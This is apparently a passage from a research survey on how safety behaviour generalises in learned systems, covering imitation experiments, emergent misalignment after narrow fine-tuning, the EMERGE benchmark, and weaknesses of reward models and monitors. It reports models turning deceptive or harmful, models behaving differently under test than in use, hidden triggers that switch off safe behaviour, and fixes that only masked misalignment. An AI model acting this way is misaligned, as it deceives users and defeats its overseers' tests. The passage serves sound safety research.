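In another experiment, the student was LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model that learned to create and update records in customer-management software. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules in its prompt. The rules required the teacher, for example, to warn the user before saving personal data and to flag phone numbers that didn't have ten digits. The student trained on 24 kinds of task and had to handle six others. It never saw the rules, so it had to infer them from the teacher's actions.

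| Student | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language agent | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Language agent | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

All the students matched their teachers about equally well on training tasks, measured on runs that the students had not trained on. On new tasks, the quadcopter students with safe teachers had six to eight times the error of the one with an unsafe teacher. The language agent's error rose by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and 1.2 with the unsafe one. The quadcopter errors are squared differences between the student's and the teacher's commands, relative to the size of the teacher's commands and multiplied by 10,000. The language agent's error is the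 share of its actions that differ from the teacher's.

These errors are departures from a safe teacher's actions, which are not necessarily dangerous. The language agent's action had to match the teacher's text exactly, so a valid warning in different words counted as an error. Developers of a real agent would also probably put the rules in its prompt. The experiment shows that a small model had trouble inferring a safety policy from examples, but it doesn't show that the model would break rules it could read.

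### Why safety might be harder to transfer

Slutzky and colleagues argue that part of the difficulty comes from safety itself, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the direct way does. Suppose two targets lie close together behind a forbidden cube. The direct routes to them are almost identical, but the safe route to one may pass the cube on the left and the safe route to the other on the right. One safe route is then a poor guide to the other.

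They study this mathematically in linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and a disturbance. A task is a matrix $Q$ that sets the cost of deviations from the desired state, and $K(Q)$ is the best controller for it. The Lipschitz constant of this mapping is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert}$$

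This is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. A higher value usually makes a mapping harder to learn from a limited number of tasks. For a safe controller, which protects against the worst disturbance, and an unsafe one, which ignores that case, they prove under certain conditions that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

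$A$ describes how the state changes without any action, $B$ describes the effect of actions, and $R$ describes their cost. The number $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how well the extreme values of these matrices line up. If $\alpha$, $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ are all 1, the fraction is $1/(6\lVert A\rVert)$. It is about 1.7 when $\lVert A\rVert=0.1$. When $\lVert A\rVert=0.2$, it falls to about 0.8, and the theorem no longer implies that the safe mapping is the harder one.

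Simulations support the claim even when the theorem's conditions do not hold. The estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controllers. In one linear system, the safe teacher's student had more than 100 times the error of the other student on new tasks.

The theory covers disturbances but not forbidden regions, and the experiments cover only imitation. The work also doesn't refute the objection about concepts, since a mapping that looks complicated can become simple in a better representation. Slutzky and colleagues themselves suggest learning representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution. Their language agent was pretrained and still did worse with the safe teacher, but it had only a billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies use as agents.

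### Training that worsens behaviour elsewhere

Training a language model on one narrow set of questions can make its answers to another set worse. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, July 2026) describes models built to have this effect.

Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on two invented characters' answers to multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, while Bob did the reverse. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model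 had not lost the knowledge it needed. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

A simple model explains the result. Let the language model be a mixture of characters $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

If training changes only the numbers $\eta_i$, following the gradient of the average reward gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

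where $r_i$ is the average reward of character $i$ on the training questions and $\bar r$ is the average for the mixture. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 on A questions, Bob earns 0 and each has a weight of one half. Then $\bar r$ is 0.3, so Alice's $\eta$ rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice eventually has all the weight. What she does with B questions does not enter the calculation.

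The same thing happened with a 27-billion-parameter model. It also happened when the two sets came from different question collections instead of carrying labels, and with 20 characters, each of whom answered questions with three of six labels. Training on questions with three of the labels raised accuracy on those questions to about 60% and lowered it to zero on the rest.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the refusals into the model, so their experiments show that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. They chose the set-up partly because frontier models can often tell a test from real use. If a model behaved differently in the two situations, the distinction between them could play the same role as the labels, and further training on test-like tasks might strengthen good behaviour only on those tasks.

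### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally change behaviour on unrelated inputs. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

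Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning in general nor the flawed code alone can explain it. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and through reinforcement learning in which models cheated to get rewards.

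One explanation is that pretraining taught the model many patterns of human behaviour, including malicious ones, and narrow fine-tuning strengthens a malicious "persona". Researchers have found directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to malicious behaviour and can be used to increase or reduce it. A single direction could explain why narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour so broadly.

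Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes safety training, so that patterns from pretraining return. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this. On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of pretrained and misaligned models had an average correlation of about 0.3, so a little of the pretrained pattern remained. When they fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more. Erosion alone does not easily explain why the content of the answers matters so much.

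Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's representation. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data received the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

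The correlation is strong, but it probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. In every dataset except the insecure-code data, prompts that left the model more freedom were also closer to the training data, so that freedom may explain part of the correlation in those three datasets.

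Their other experiments support the role of the data more directly. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The internal directions also differed between datasets. In one model, the direction from medical advice was similar to the one from financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. This counts against a single persona direction behind every case, though several related patterns could still exist.

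Adjusting the training schedule is unlikely to be an easy fix for misalignment. In most of the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, misalignment grew as the model fitted the narrow data better. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none gave clearly better behaviour at the same training loss.

### Measuring misalignment by behaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one misalignment rate from a small set of questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce EMERGE, a benchmark that separates eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. Two language models judge the answers. For behaviour $b$, the score is

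$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

where $r_b(M)$ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_b(M')$ the rate after it. If the rate rises from 50% to 80%, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because the model has gone 60% of the way to the worst possible rate. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets.

| Model | Average over all behaviours | Deception |
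|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Susceptibility was not clearly related to size, and deception increased in every model. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, which is further evidence that the content of the answers matters.

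The usual eight questions measured the overall amount of change fairly well but often did not show what kind of change had occurred. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions but a discrimination score of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who relied on the eight questions could conclude that a fine-tuned model was safe when it had become more deceptive.

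Some of the differences between models may have other causes. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on general ability tests, so part of its high score may reflect worse answers. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of its network unchanged, which may explain its near-zero score. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each combination only once. Their earlier work and that of others shows that judges and thresholds also affect such scores.

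### Overseers face the same shifts

The models that developers use to train and supervise language models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, so its mistakes affect what the language model learns. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two designs. An explicit reward model has a separate output for the score, while an implicit one derives the score from the probabilities a language model gives to the answer. Implicit models were less robust to changes in an answer's tokens but did as well or better when the subject changed. As with classifiers, robustness to one kind of shift did not guarantee robustness to another.

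Classifiers that monitor conversations can learn the wrong task. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a model trained to detect cyber harm also flagged other kinds of harm, although its prompt mentioned only cyber harm. Another model, trained to detect harm, still answered yes for harmful conversations when asked a new question, "is the user French?" Further training on following instructions largely corrected both errors and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

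A monitor's confidence can become misleading even if it still ranks conversations correctly. Suppose half of the conversations in its training data were harmful, but only 1% are in real use. After this label shift, when the monitor gives a conversation a 90% probability of being harmful, the correct figure is about 8%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers small, fast classifiers, says that calibration deteriorates faster than accuracy under such shifts. It adds that safety criteria themselves change, so a monitor can become outdated even if the conversations stay the same.

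Because many products share a base model, a single weakness can also affect all of them. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots could inherit hidden flaws from their underlying language models. For instance, a harmless-looking phrase in the pretraining data might have become a trigger that switches off safe behaviour, and robot developers often cannot inspect those data. A monitor built on the same base model might have the same flaw as the model it supervises.

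### Broader training, staged release and monitoring

The clearest evidence for broader training data comes from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became less likely as the coin's position varied more in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins elsewhere in the test. Even this limited variation was enough because it separated the coin from the right end. This suggests choosing safety training examples, such as permission requests in several programs, that distinguish the intended rule from likely shortcuts.

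It is less clear how far this works for language agents. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* found good transfer across forms of authorisation, whereas Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more training on a limited set of tasks will be enough. Remedies for emergent misalignment have reduced it but not fully removed it. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies only hid it, so that the models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a particular context appeared. Tests after fine-tuning therefore need contexts that differ from those used in the remedy.

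In a staged deployment, developers release a model to a few users first, correct the failures they find and then widen access. This can reveal situations that the safety data missed if the early users resemble the later ones. The evidence for staged deployment is mostly indirect, and an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues illustrates a possible limit. They built a model from characters that answer questions only up to a certain year, then trained it on questions labelled 2025 and later on questions labelled 2026. Each round improved answers for that round's year, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Here too, the researchers had designed the model to fail this way. If real models behaved similarly, each update would repair known failures without preventing the next ones. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing unnecessary clues about time from prompts and finding ways to give reliable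 feedback on any task.

Monitoring can catch some failures that training and early release miss. A detector could flag unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person or a stronger model, but it may raise too many false alarms. Low confidence alone is an unreliable signal, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* treats finding better signals as an open problem. Developers can improve a monitor by regularly checking it against newly labelled conversations and recalibrating it when the share of harmful ones changes. For an agent with access to a database, a fixed rule requiring approval for every deletion is more dependable, because it works even if neither the agent nor the monitor recognises the situation.
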